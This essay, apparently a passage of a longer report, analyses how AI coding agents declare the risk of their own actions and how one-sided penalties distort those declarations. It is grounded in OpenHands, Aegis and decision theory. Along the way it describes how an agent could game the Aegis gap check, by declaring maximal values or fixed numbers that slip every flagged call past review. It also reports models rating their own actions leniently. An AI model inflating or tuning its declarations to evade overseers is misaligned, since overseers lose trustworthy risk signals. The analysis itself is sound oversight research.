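# Self-Declared Risk in AI Agents: What One-Sided Penalties Teach and How to Score the Reports

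## How AI agents declare the risk of their own actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or browse websites. Some of these actions can do harm, such as deleting work that nobody backed up or sending private data to a stranger. A risk declaration is the agent's statement, made just before it acts, of how harmful the action might be. An overseer, either a person or a program applying a fixed rule, uses the declaration to decide whether to allow, review or block the action.

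Asking agents to declare risk is useful because people can't pay close attention to every permission prompt. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stop reading them closely. With these declarations, the software can interrupt people only for actions the agent calls risky.

Some coding agents have the model declare the risk of its own actions. In Cline, the model marks every terminal command with a yes-or-no flag called `requires_approval`. Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* gives running a test suite as a typical "no" and deleting files as a typical "yes", but the flag is not based on a fixed list of commands. As of October 2025, the code editor Windsurf had an automatic mode that relied on its agent to judge whether a command needed the user's permission. Most coding agents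 still don't use this design. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and describes only one, the open-source OpenHands, in which the acting model rates its own actions. Several of the others can send doubtful actions to a separate model, and the rest use fixed rules or very little checking.

### From tool call to confirmation in OpenHands

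OpenHands adds a required `security_risk` field to each tool's schema, the machine-readable list of what a model must supply when it uses the tool. (The configuration notes limit this to tools that do more than read.) The model writes a command and its risk level in the same call. The *Security* page of the OpenHands documentation gives the example of `rm -rf /tmp/cache`, which deletes a folder of temporary files, with the field set to HIGH.

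OpenHands then extracts the level from the call and stores it with its record of the action. A component called `LLMSecurityAnalyzer` returns the stored level when other parts of the program request it, but does no analysis of its own. The rating requires no extra model call, which is much of its appeal.

A separate component, the confirmation policy, decides what to do with the level. The default policy works like this:

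| Level | Typical actions | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | reading files, searching | runs |
| MEDIUM | editing or creating files, calls to other services | runs |
| HIGH | deleting files, system commands, gaining extra privileges | waits for the user |
| UNKNOWN | ambiguous commands, or no level given | waits for the user |

If the action needs confirmation, the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the agent may try something safer. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separates risk rating from enforcement so that developers can change either one alone. A developer can lower the cut-off to MEDIUM or LOW, require confirmation for every action, or turn confirmation off.

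With the default cut-off, the four levels lead to only two outcomes. An edit labeled LOW or MEDIUM goes ahead, while one labeled HIGH stops the session until somebody answers. The documented design keeps an audit trail of these decisions but does not score the declared level against what the action later did. Some other designs do, and may use a one-sided penalty, such as the Aegis formula, which penalizes an agent for declaring too little risk but not for declaring too much.

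### Probability, severity, expected harm and levels

Whether a declaration is too low depends on what it was supposed to measure, and "risk" can mean at least four things.

A declaration may state a probability, such as a 10% chance that a command destroys something of value, or a severity, meaning how bad the damage would be if it happened. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring the mistakes of AI agents, grades severity partly by how hard an action is to undo and how much it touches. A read that changes nothing scores zero for irreversibility. Deletions, database writes, outside messages and payments score near the top, because undoing them takes a backup, a willing counterparty or a ruling.

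Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. A 50% chance of losing $100 and a 1% chance of losing $5,000 both have an expected harm of $50, so a declaration of expected harm alone doesn't show which risk the agent faces.

The last kind of declaration is a level, given as a word or a grade, and the deployed systems use this kind. Levels are easy to write and act on, but they tend to mix the other quantities, such as likelihood and severity. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade agents' actions from 0 to 3, with 3 the safest. Its rubric gives a 1 both to a likely mild risk and to a possible severe one, so someone who sees only the grade cannot tell which it was.

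The OpenHands levels mostly sort actions by type. Deleting files is HIGH, so the command that clears out temporary files is HIGH, though the chance that anyone misses those files is presumably tiny. The label correctly describes the operation but would be far too high as an estimate of probability. Nobody can determine whether an agent exaggerates with a label like this until someone ties the label to a quantity.

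Probability is the easiest of the four to test against events, and the rest of the discussion mostly uses it. *True risk* here means the probability of harm given everything the agent knows when it reports. An agent under-declares when it reports a probability lower than the true risk, and over-declares when it reports a higher one.

### Self-declaration and rating by an assessor

An assessor is a program, model or person that rates the action independently of the agent's declaration. One example is the reviewer agent in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex must request approval to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how the reviewer takes the request in place of a human, looks at the conversation and the exact action, and returns a decision with reasons. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer path or stop and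 ask the user.

The argument for splitting the roles is that the main agent is optimized to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Anthropic goes further in Claude Code by removing the agent's own messages from the transcript before a classifier checks its actions, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

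There is also evidence that models judge their own work leniently even without an incentive to do so. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as less risky when they had just produced it than when they saw the same action in a fresh conversation. In one setting, a model became five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed a malicious planted instruction. The tests were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is uncertain. But OpenHands asks for the rating together with the action, which is close to one of the formats where the bias appeared, so self-declared risk may well be too low by default. A one-sided penalty is meant to correct that error.

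Asking an agent to declare the risk of its own actions can help because the agent may know things that the assessor does not. An assessor that sees less can be harder to fool, but it also has less information for judging the action. Anthropic acknowledges one such case: if an agent cancels a job using an ID number that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up, although the agent's own context contains the answer.

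OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* describes rule-based analyzers that look for known dangerous patterns, on the grounds that someone can manipulate the model. OpenHands can also consult an outside service that scores the action. When a developer combines these assessors with the agent's declaration, OpenHands uses the highest concrete rating. An assessor can therefore raise a LOW declaration but can't lower a HIGH one, so even without a penalty, the combination corrects only declarations that understate the risk.

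### What "learning" can mean

To say that a rule "teaches" an agent to declare high risk can mean several things, and they run on different machinery.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and developers compute a reward for each attempt and adjust the model's weights so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. If the reward includes a deduction for under-declared risk, the model's declarations will also change, without anyone having to explain the rule to it. This change persists after training ends.

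A model with fixed weights can still adapt within a session because it reads its instructions and the session's history. OpenHands puts its guidelines for rating risk in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session, and developers can replace them. One sample replacement tells the agent to use HIGH whenever it sends data outside. The agent also receives a message when an action is rejected, so it can learn mid-session that HIGH brings delay and sometimes refusal. This gives it an incentive to avoid HIGH even without a penalty. The declared level can also have little to do with the command itself. Some of the project's sample code asks the agent to print "hello world" and, in capital letters, to mark this as a high-risk action, a demonstration that works only if the model complies.

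Developers can also change how often agents declare high risk through their choice of models and prompts. Wang and colleagues built their toolkit to run on models from more than 100 providers and tested 14 models on it. A company tired of interruptions can switch to a model that declares HIGH less often, or reword the prompt until its current model does. A company that has just lost a database will probably do the reverse. In both cases, the overseer sees declarations drift as if a model had learned to report differently, even if no model has learned anything.

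If the prompt states a penalty, the experiment measures how the model adapts within a session. The result may not hold for a model trained under the same penalty for thousands of episodes.

### A running example: 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions of three kinds. The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Kind of action | Number | True risk of each | Expected harms |
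|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Doubtful | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Dangerous | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 2.7% on average | 27 |

The base rate, the share of all actions that turn out harmful, is 2.7%. The overseer has time to review 100 actions.

For comparison, Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which denied 7. The snapshot suggests that real harms may be much rarer than 2.7%, although a denial is not the same as a harm. The share under review, about 7%, is close to the 10% here.

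Suppose the agent can declare only "high" or "low", and declares "high" for the doubtful and dangerous actions. That makes 100 high declarations, the most the overseer can handle. On average, 18 of them are harmful, and the other 82 are false alarms, harmless actions declared high-risk. The 900 low declarations include 9 misses, harmful actions declared low-risk. If the agent declared "high" for only the 20 dangerous actions, false alarms would fall from 82 to 10 and misses would rise from 9 to 17.

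Engineers usually quote these errors as rates. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that get a low rating, here 9 out of 27, or one third. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that get a high rating, here 82 out of 973, or about 8%. Anthropic reports both rates for its classifier. It let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in ordinary traffic.

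A miss differs from an under-declaration, because a single outcome is very weak evidence of whether the agent reported what it knew. The 9 misses above come from routine actions with a true risk of 1%, and an agent that calls a 1% risk "low" has reported properly even if the action then causes harm. Similarly, 72 of the 80 doubtful actions will turn out harmless on average, but flagging them was still reasonable if the overseer wanted to look at anything with a 10% risk.

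Stated risks are easier to check over many actions. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. An agent that states 1%, 10% and 50% for the three kinds of action is calibrated, because about 8 of the 80 actions it puts at 10% go wrong, and the other two kinds also go wrong at about their stated rates. An agent that states 50% for every action is badly calibrated, since only 27 in 1,000 go wrong. An agent that states 2.7% for every action is calibrated, but its declarations don't help the overseer choose which 100 to review. Giving the same report for actions whose true risks differ is called pooling.

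Suppose the overseer penalizes this agent whenever it declares less than the true risk, but never when it declares more. Will training, what the agent reads in a session, or its developers' choices lead it to declare high risk for all 1,000 actions? If so, can the declarations still help the overseer decide where to use 100 reviews? And what scoring method would lead the agent to report 1%, 10% and 50% when its information supports those risks?

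## Why free over-declaration makes the highest report the safest

The Aegis formula comes from Aegis, an open-source Python library that the developer Dongha Koo started in March 2026. The library intercepts an agent's tool calls and decides whether they may run. One of its checks compares the impact an agent declares for an action with a separate assessor's estimate, and counts the difference only when the agent's figure is lower.

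### How Aegis computes the gap

For each call, the agent declares six numbers between 0 and 1 for how much the action can destroy, how much data it exposes, how many resources it uses, whether it gains extra privileges, whether anyone can undo it, and how far down a chain of delegating agents it sits. The numbers measure severity, so a declared 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of harm.

The assessor produces six numbers of its own. It is a set of keyword rules that look for words like "delete" or "send" in the tool's name, the target and the names of the arguments, and it never reads the agent's numbers. Aegis' *The Justification Gap in 14,285 Tau-Bench Tool Calls* defines the shortfall in each dimension *k*, and then the overall gap, as

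$$\text{shortfall}_k = \max(0,\ \text{assessed}_k - \text{declared}_k)$$

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \text{shortfall}_k^2}}{\sqrt{6}}$$

Dividing by √6 keeps the gap between 0 and 1. A call with a gap of up to 0.15 is approved, one with a gap of up to 0.40 goes to a human, and anything larger is blocked. Suppose the assessor rates an ordinary deletion at 0.7 for destructiveness and 0 for everything else. If the agent declares nothing, the gap is about 0.29 and the call goes to a human. If it declares 0.5 for destructiveness, the gap is 0.08 and the call is approved.

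The design is meant to catch agents that describe a harmful action as innocuous. Aegis does not penalize over-declaration because "over-reporting is conservative and safe". A better reason is that keyword rules miss some harmful actions. By the post's own account, a tool with a Korean name meaning "delete order" would score zero for destructiveness, and the rules would also miss the harm in a tool called `reconcile_accounts` that quietly deletes old rows. If an agent knew what such a tool did and declared 0.7, a penalty for exceeding the assessor's rating would punish an accurate report.

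But no assessed number can exceed 1, so an agent that declares 1 in every dimension always has a gap of zero and passes this check whatever it is about to do. The post proves a weaker version of this, that declaring something can never give a larger gap than declaring nothing, and presents it as a safety property. It also has the assessor ignore the declaration so that the agent cannot game the result. This protects the assessor's rating, but the gap compares that rating with the declaration, which the agent still chooses.

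In this check, then, declaring a higher risk reduces scrutiny. An OpenHands agent that declares HIGH has to wait for the user, while an Aegis agent that declares the maximum gets approval. But the gap is only one of several checks. Aegis' *Architecture* also lists rules about types of action, impact scores and whole plans, any of which can stop a deletion that has a gap of zero. An agent is penalized for exaggerating only if a developer writes one of those rules to use the declared numbers, not just the assessor's.

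### A run in which no agent declared anything

Aegis ran the assessor on 14,285 tool calls from 1,960 existing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sessions on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. With every declaration set to zero, the check approved 90.3% of the calls, sent 9.7% to a human and blocked none. Airline calls went to a human about twice as often as shop calls, and the rate differed little between the two models.

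With every declaration at zero, the gap equals the size of the assessor's own rating. The figures describe the keyword rules and the mix of tools in the benchmark. They don't show how agents respond to a one-sided penalty, because no agent faced one.

The run is more useful for showing how the assessor errs. One of the shop's tools, `find_user_id_by_email`, takes an email address and returns a customer number. It changes nothing and sends nothing out. But the word "email" is on three of the assessor's lists (verbs for exporting data, outside destinations and personal details), so the assessor rates the tool 0.9 for data exposure. This produces a gap of 0.367, the highest in the dataset, on each of 695 calls.

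Those 695 calls are half of the roughly 1,385 that went to a human. Another 283 handed a customer over to a human colleague, which the rules flag because of the word "transfer".

If an agent honestly declares zero exposure for the email lookup, the call goes to review every time, but if it declares 0.54, the call passes. Aegis predicts that an agent that declares honestly will have review rates close to zero except on novel calls. That can't be right for this tool, because the honest declaration is the same number as no declaration. The review rate falls if the agent learns to predict the assessor, which is a different skill from judging risk.

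It wouldn't have to predict very well. By the post's figures, six tools account for the calls that went to a human. Declaring a fixed 0.54 for data exposure and 0.1 for destructiveness on every call brings all six under the 0.15 limit. A developer who was tired of the interruptions could write those two numbers into the agent's prompt.

The post calls the lookup error a usability problem because the software only prompts a human and does not kill the agent. It also shows a fix, though an awkward one. The library's override rules can raise a rating but not lower it, so the developer has to replace the scoring component with a custom one. Until someone does, the check rewards agents for overstating risk on the calls where doing so is least justified.

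### The best report when the two errors cost different amounts

The problem is more general than this formula. Suppose an agent reports a number *r*, and someone later compares it with a value *Y*, which could be an assessor's rating or the actual damage. The penalty is *a* for each unit by which the report falls short of *Y*, and *b* for each unit by which it exceeds *Y*. The agent doesn't know *Y* in advance, but it has some idea of which values are likely.

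Consider raising the report a little. If *Y* turns out to be above *r*, the increase saves *a* per unit. If *Y* turns out to be at or below *r*, the increase costs *b* per unit. Raising the report is worthwhile as long as

$$a \cdot P(Y > r) > b \cdot P(Y \le r)$$

and the two sides balance when

$$P(Y \le r) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The best report is therefore the *a*/(*a*+*b*) quantile of the agent's forecast for *Y*, which is the value the agent believes *Y* has probability *a*/(*a*+*b*) of not exceeding. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the general form of this old result in decision theory.

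Say an agent thinks the assessor will rate an action 0.3 with probability 60%, 0.5 with probability 30%, and 0.7 with probability 10%. Its average expectation is 0.4. What it should report depends on the penalties:

| Cost of under-declaring compared with over-declaring | Quantile | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 50% | 0.3 |
| 4 times as high | 80% | 0.5 |
| 19 times as high | 95% | 0.7 |
| over-declaring is free | 100% | 0.7 or anything higher |

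The agent's beliefs are the same in every row. None of these penalties gets it to report its average of 0.4, because a penalty proportional to the error leads it to report a quantile.

Gneiting's theorem covers the cases where both errors are penalized, and *b* = 0 is the limit of those cases. If over-declaring carries no penalty, raising the report never increases the expected penalty, and it lowers it whenever *Y* might exceed the current report. So the agent should report at least the highest value it considers possible, which is the top of the scale if it can't rule anything out. The argument also works for other penalties that grow with the shortfall, including one based on squared shortfalls like the Aegis gap.

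In one of Gneiting's simulations, a badly matched penalty rewards an uninformative report. Three forecasters predict the daily price of a volatile asset 100,000 times. A statistician knows the process that generates the prices and forecasts the true expected value each day. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. When Gneiting scores them by relative error, which divides the size of the miss by the forecast, the optimist wins with an average error of 0.87, against the statistician's 0.97. Under that score, a forecast that is too high loses at most 1 point, while one that is too low can lose any amount. Over-forecasting is still penalized, but the cap on the penalty is enough for a constant high forecast to beat the statistician's.

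Many declarations are a simple flag, high or low. Let *f* be what the agent pays for a false alarm and *m* what it pays for a miss, and let *p* be the true risk. Declaring "high" costs (1 − *p*)*f* on average, and declaring "low" costs *pm*. "High" is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{f}{f+m}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a version in which correct answers can carry penalties too. Elkan considers penalties reasonable only if a wrong answer always carries a larger one than the right answer. If the penalty for a false alarm is no larger than the penalty for correctly keeping quiet, while the penalty for a miss is still larger than the penalty for a correct warning, the best policy is to "label all examples positive".

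In the running example of 1,000 actions, if the penalty for a miss is 19 times the penalty for a false alarm, the agent's threshold for flagging is 5%. The agent then flags the doubtful and dangerous actions, which suits an overseer who can review 100. If the ratio is only 4, the threshold is 20% and the agent flags just the dangerous actions. If the ratio is above 99, the threshold drops below 1% and the agent flags everything. So flagging everything can be the agent's best policy even when false alarms are penalized, as long as that penalty is small enough relative to the penalty for a miss.

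At *f* = 0 the threshold is zero. An agent that still flags only the 100 riskier actions is penalized for the 9 expected misses among the routine ones. If it flagged all 1,000, it would receive no penalty.

### When honesty ties with exaggeration

This shows that no report does better than the highest one. Whether lower reports do worse depends on what the agent knows.

Suppose the agent knows exactly how the assessor will rate its action. This is realistic for Aegis, whose keyword rules are public and always give the same call the same rating. If the rating will be 0.7, every declaration from 0.7 to 1 has a gap of zero, so an honest 0.7 does as well as a 1. The agent therefore only weakly prefers the top report, meaning that no other report beats it but some may equal it.

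In reinforcement learning, if the honest report and the inflated one earn the same reward, the penalty doesn't push the model towards either, and the model may keep whatever habit it started with. An agent that begins by reporting honestly could continue to do so if the one-sided penalty were the only influence on its reports.

The range of tied reports in Aegis is wider still if the agent cares only about the verdict. Gaps of 0.02 and 0.14 both lead to approval. When the rating is 0.7 in one dimension and 0 in the others, any declaration from about 0.34 upwards passes, including some that understate the impact by half. An agent trained on those verdicts would have a reason to declare enough to pass, but not to declare 1. On the tau-bench calls, the assessor always rated resource use, extra privileges and depth of delegation at zero, so training on those calls would give the agent no reason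 to raise or lower those three numbers. Under this design, an agent is therefore more likely to pad its declarations by a comfortable amount than to always declare the maximum.

None of this helps an honest agent when the assessor's rating is too high. With the email lookup, the honest report of zero isn't among the tied reports, so the agent has to exaggerate to pass.

Uncertainty always breaks the tie towards the higher report. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the rating will be 0.7 but thinks there is a 5% chance of 1. With a penalty of *a* per unit of shortfall, declaring 0.7 incurs an average penalty of 0.015*a*, while declaring 1 incurs none. The difference is small, but over-declaring carries no penalty to offset it, so the agent strictly prefers the top report. It is less clear how quickly training would pick this up, because ordinary variation between attempts could hide an advantage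 of 0.015*a* per action for a long time.

The pull is much stronger if the overseer compares declarations with outcomes. Even an agent that knows its true risks perfectly doesn't know which actions will go wrong. Suppose it reports a probability, and pays *a* times the shortfall from 1 whenever an action causes harm. For the 1,000 actions, the expected charges are:

| What the agent reports | Expected charge |
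|---|---|
| 0% for every action | 27*a* |
| the true risks of 1%, 10% and 50% | 21.1*a* |
| 50% for every action | 13.5*a* |
| 100% for every action | 0 |

The calibrated agent is penalized more than one that declares a 50% risk every time. In the running example, the overseer penalizes declarations below the true risk, and the effect depends on how it learns that risk. If the overseer could observe the true risk directly and the agent knew it too, honest and exaggerated reports would score equally well. In practice, the overseer has to use an imperfect rating or a record of what went wrong, and the agent can seldom be certain what either will show.

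Adding a proportional penalty for over-declaration would stop the agent from always reporting 100%, but it wouldn't produce honest probabilities. Because each outcome is either harm or no harm, the agent's best report would be 0% when the true risk is below *b*/(*a*+*b*) and 100% when it is above, which is the same threshold as for the yes/no flag. Getting the agent to report a 10% risk as 10% takes a proper scoring rule, in which the penalties aren't proportional to the error.

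### Costs outside the penalty formula

The argument also assumes that a high report never disadvantages the agent, even outside the penalty formula. Setting the penalty for over-declaration to zero can't guarantee this, because a high report may lead to a delay or a refusal, and either is a setback for an agent trained to finish tasks.

Suppose the agent loses *c* for every high declaration, whether or not the action would have caused harm. Declaring "high" is then worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *c*/*m*. If the loss from the delay is a fifth of the loss from a miss, the agent flags only the 20 dangerous actions. If it is more than half, the agent never flags anything, even an action with a 50% chance of harm. Its best policy has gone from "always high" to "always low", even though the formula still penalizes only under-declaring. Predicting whether an agent will over-declare or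 under-declare therefore requires adding up all the consequences of a high report, and the penalty formula may be a small part of them.

A designer can also deliberately penalize over-declaration. Aegis took the name of its main data structure, ActionClaim, from COA-MAS, a framework described in *AI Agents Can Delete Your Production Database* (Carvalho, 2026). COA-MAS has similar dimensions and the same limits of 0.15 and 0.40. It also uses a one-sided formula, but with a different comparison, because it penalizes impact above the agent's mandate, meaning what the person or agent who assigned the task authorized.

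Suppose the mandate allows a destructiveness of 0.25. If the formula uses the agent's own estimate, as Carvalho's sample claim suggests, then inflating the estimate to 0.5 gives a gap of 0.30 and sends the action to a human. Inflating it to 0.75 gives a gap of 1.2 and blocks the action. In a dimension where the mandate allows nothing, any estimate above zero blocks the action. Declaring all ones, which always passes the Aegis gap check, would get the COA-MAS agent blocked almost everywhere.

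COA-MAS also checks for understatement. A separate gateway compares each actual tool call with the declaration before letting the call through. In Carvalho's example, an agent declares 0.25 for clearing old sessions and then tries to delete the users table, which the gateway rates at 1. The difference of 0.75 exceeds the allowed 0.20, so the gateway blocks the command. Carvalho reports no test of how agents behave under these rules, but the incentive at least differs from the one in Aegis, because an agent can lose by declaring too much or too little risk.

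### How many false alarms are worth having

In the Aegis gap check, a high declaration makes approval easier, so free over-declaration there can't be defended as a safe excess of caution. That defence deserves a proper answer for designs like OpenHands, where declaring "high" does lead to a review.

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyze such errors. It describes an observer who must sort cases into two kinds when the evidence for them overlaps. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, use the example of a scowling face, which may be a sign of anger or just of concentration. The observer sets a criterion at some intensity of scowl and treats every face beyond it as angry. Faces beyond the criterion are either correct detections or false alarms, and the rest are either misses or correct rejections.

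The theory separates the observer's sensitivity, which is how well the evidence distinguishes the two kinds, from where the observer sets the criterion. The best criterion depends on how common each kind is and on the penalty for each error. Moving it trades one error for the other. In the running example, flagging the doubtful actions as well as the dangerous ones catches 8 more harms and adds 72 false alarms, but the agent is no better at recognizing danger. Removing the penalty for false alarms lowers the criterion until the agent flags every action.

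A low criterion can still be the right one. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this to explain why the body's defenses, such as anxiety, pain and vomiting, so often go off when they aren't needed. Suppose an animal hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and failing to run from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. For noises at that threshold, the animal is behaving as well as it can even though 99 out of 100 flights are false alarms.

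The defence of caution is therefore right that a high rate of false alarms doesn't prove a system is badly tuned. Elkan gives approximate payoffs for a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, while refusing an honest one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With those numbers, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, even though the customer is almost certainly honest. For a $100 payment, the threshold is about 15%.

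But both calculations include the harm from a false alarm. The animal should run from every noise that could possibly be a lion if the 100 calories count as zero. If the bank ignores the annoyance and the lost fee, it should refuse every payment that could possibly be fraudulent.

The same thing happens with the 1,000 actions. Assume for now that the overseer can review any number of actions and that a review always prevents the harm. The table shows the total cost of each policy, including reviews and the harms that get through.

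| Actions declared high | Harms missed | Review costs 1, harm costs 50 | Review costs 1, harm costs 200 | Review counted as free, harm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 1,350 | 5,400 | 1,350 |
| 20 dangerous | 17 | 870 | 3,420 | 850 |
| 100 dangerous and doubtful | 9 | 550 | 1,900 | 450 |
| all 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If one harm is as bad as 50 reviews, flagging 100 actions is best, and flagging everything is nearly twice as bad. If one harm is as bad as 200 reviews, flagging everything is best. An overseer in charge of something very dangerous may well be in that position, and then an agent that always declares "high" does no damage beyond making the declaration pointless. In the last column, flagging everything is best because the reviews aren't counted. A one-sided penalty puts the agent in that column whatever the real tradeoff between harms and reviews.

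In nature, a false alarm usually harms the animal that raises it. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models animals that call and flee at the same moment, so a caller that raises a false alarm wastes energy and loses the chance to go on feeding. An alarm that goes off too easily also does lasting physical damage, according to *The evolution of personality disorders*. These harms keep the threshold for raising an alarm from falling. Under a one-sided penalty, the agent decides how many alarms to raise and the overseer does the extra work, so the agent has no similar reason to hold back.

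A well-tuned alarm can become too sensitive when its surroundings get safer. *Evolutionary psychiatry* makes this point about human fears, which evolved when life was more dangerous and now cause a lot of unnecessary suffering. An agent could have the same problem if its developers trained it on deletions in a live database and then deployed it in a disposable test environment. The word "delete" would still trigger a warning, though the chance of losing anything had fallen. A penalty for false alarms would give the agent a reason to adjust its warnings to the new environment.

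Nesse adds that better information reduces false alarms without making anyone less safe, because it helps distinguish lions from other noises. Overseers would most like to see this improvement, but an agent that can over-declare without penalty has no reason to seek better information. For example, it could check whether a folder has a backup before declaring the risk of deleting it, but it gains nothing from checking if it will declare "high" either way.

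## When inflated warnings lose their information

An agent that overstates every risk can still be useful to an overseer. Suppose in the running example it declares 20% for the 900 routine actions, 60% for the 80 doubtful ones and 90% for the 20 dangerous ones. All three numbers are far too high but in the right order, so an overseer who reviews the 100 actions with the highest declarations covers 18 of the 27 expected harms, the same as with honest reports. The overseer doesn't need to know how much the agent exaggerates.

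An overseer can estimate actual probabilities from a record of outcomes, a correction called recalibration. If 8 of 80 actions declared at 60% go wrong, the overseer can read the next 60% as 10%. Reliable estimates need a longer record, because chance alone could easily turn that 8 into a 5 or an 11. Somebody also has to redo the recalibration whenever the developers change the model or its prompt.

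Recalibration doesn't help with pooling, where the agent gives different actions the same risk score. If it declares 100% for all 1,000 actions, recalibration can only correct every score to the base rate of 2.7%. Without other information, the overseer has to pick its 100 reviews at random, and those cover 2.7 expected harms instead of 18. The economist Előd Takáts modelled the same loss of information in banks' reports of suspicious payments.

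Between these extremes, the damage depends on which actions share a report and on how many the overseer can review:

| What the agent's reports separate | Harms covered by 100 reviews | Harms covered by 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| all three kinds, honestly or inflated | 18 | 10 |
| routine from the rest | 18 | 3.6 |
| dangerous from the rest | 11.4 | 10 |
| nothing | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Giving the doubtful and dangerous actions the same report does harm when the overseer has to choose among them. An overseer that can do 100 reviews loses no coverage, because it was going to review all of these actions anyway, but one that can do only 20 loses almost two thirds of its coverage.

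### How inflation turns into pooling

The most obvious cause is that a declared risk cannot exceed 100%. An agent that doubles its true risks declares 2% for routine actions, 20% for doubtful ones and 100% for dangerous ones, which are still in order. If it multiplies them by ten, it declares 100% for both doubtful and dangerous actions, and an overseer cannot tell them apart. In principle, an agent could declare 99.1%, 99.5% and 99.9% instead, and an overseer could still distinguish the three. But a one-sided penalty gives the agent no reason to keep those gaps, and a slight reason to close them.

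On a scale with few levels, inflation gives different risks the same rating. If an OpenHands agent would honestly rate the three kinds of action LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, moving everything up one level makes the last two both HIGH. With a yes-or-no flag like Cline's, raising every answer one level flags every action. Only some outside pressure, such as a limit on the number of high declarations, would then make the agent choose which actions to declare high.

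Pooling can also arise when each agent ranks its own actions perfectly. Suppose two agents each take half of the 1,000 actions. Agent A honestly reports 1%, 10% and 50%, while agent B reports 10%, 50% and 90% for the same three kinds of action. A report of 10% could then be for a doubtful action from A or a routine one from B. If the overseer can't tell the agents apart, the best 100 actions for it to review are B's 10 at 90%, the 50 at 50%, and 40 picked at random from the 490 at 10%. Those cover about 14.7 expected harms. If the overseer knows which agent sent each report, it can recalibrate the two agents' reports separately and get back to 18.

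Economists call this muddled information. *Private Languages* (2026) credits the idea to Frankel and Kartik, who studied people with different, hidden abilities to game a signal. A high value might reflect what the signal is meant to measure or only skill at gaming it. A company that runs many models under many prompts could easily have this problem, especially if it changes them too often to build a record for each.

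### When exaggerating costs nothing

The standard theory of such messages comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender has information that a receiver lacks, and the receiver acts on the sender's message. The messages are "cheap talk", meaning that sending one has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, whether or not it is true. The sender wants the receiver to act somewhat differently from how the receiver would if fully informed. In equilibrium, where neither side wants to change its strategy given the other's, the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

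Suppose an action's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the overseer wants scrutiny equal to the risk. The agent prefers scrutiny 0.1 above the risk, perhaps because its developers blame it more for a missed risk than for a delay. Each side is worse off the further the scrutiny is from what it wants.

Exact reports can't last. If the overseer took reports at face value, an agent facing a risk of 0.30 would report 0.40. The overseer would learn to subtract 0.1, the agent would add another 0.1, and so on.

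Reports can stay informative if the agent has only two coarse messages to choose from. Let "low" mean a risk below 0.3 and "high" a risk above it. The overseer sets scrutiny to the average risk in the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An agent with a risk of exactly 0.3 would like scrutiny of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response, so it doesn't care which message it sends. An agent with a lower risk prefers "low", and one with a higher risk prefers "high". Neither has a reason to lie, because switching messages would change scrutiny by 0.5 and bring it no closer to the level the agent wants.

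With these preferences, each interval has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, and three such intervals don't fit between 0 and 1. A bias of 0.01 leaves room for seven levels. A bias of 0.25 or more leaves room for only one, so the messages carry no information. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that messages are more informative when the two sides want more similar things. A three-level scale may therefore be less of a defect than it looks, because a biased agent might not be able to use even three levels credibly.

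Some agents may want the strongest response whatever the risk, for instance because any review shifts the blame to the reviewer. Such an agent would always send whichever message brought the most scrutiny, so its messages would carry no information about the risk. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a game in which every sender, good or bad, wants more cooperation from the receiver. In the same game, messages can carry some information again if sending one is even slightly worse for one kind of sender than for another.

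### When exaggerating costs something

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies senders who do face a penalty for exaggerating, such as a stock analyst who recommends shares too warmly. If each further bit of exaggeration hurts the analyst more than the last, through legal risk or a bad conscience, the analyst inflates the recommendation up to the point where going further would hurt as much as it helped.

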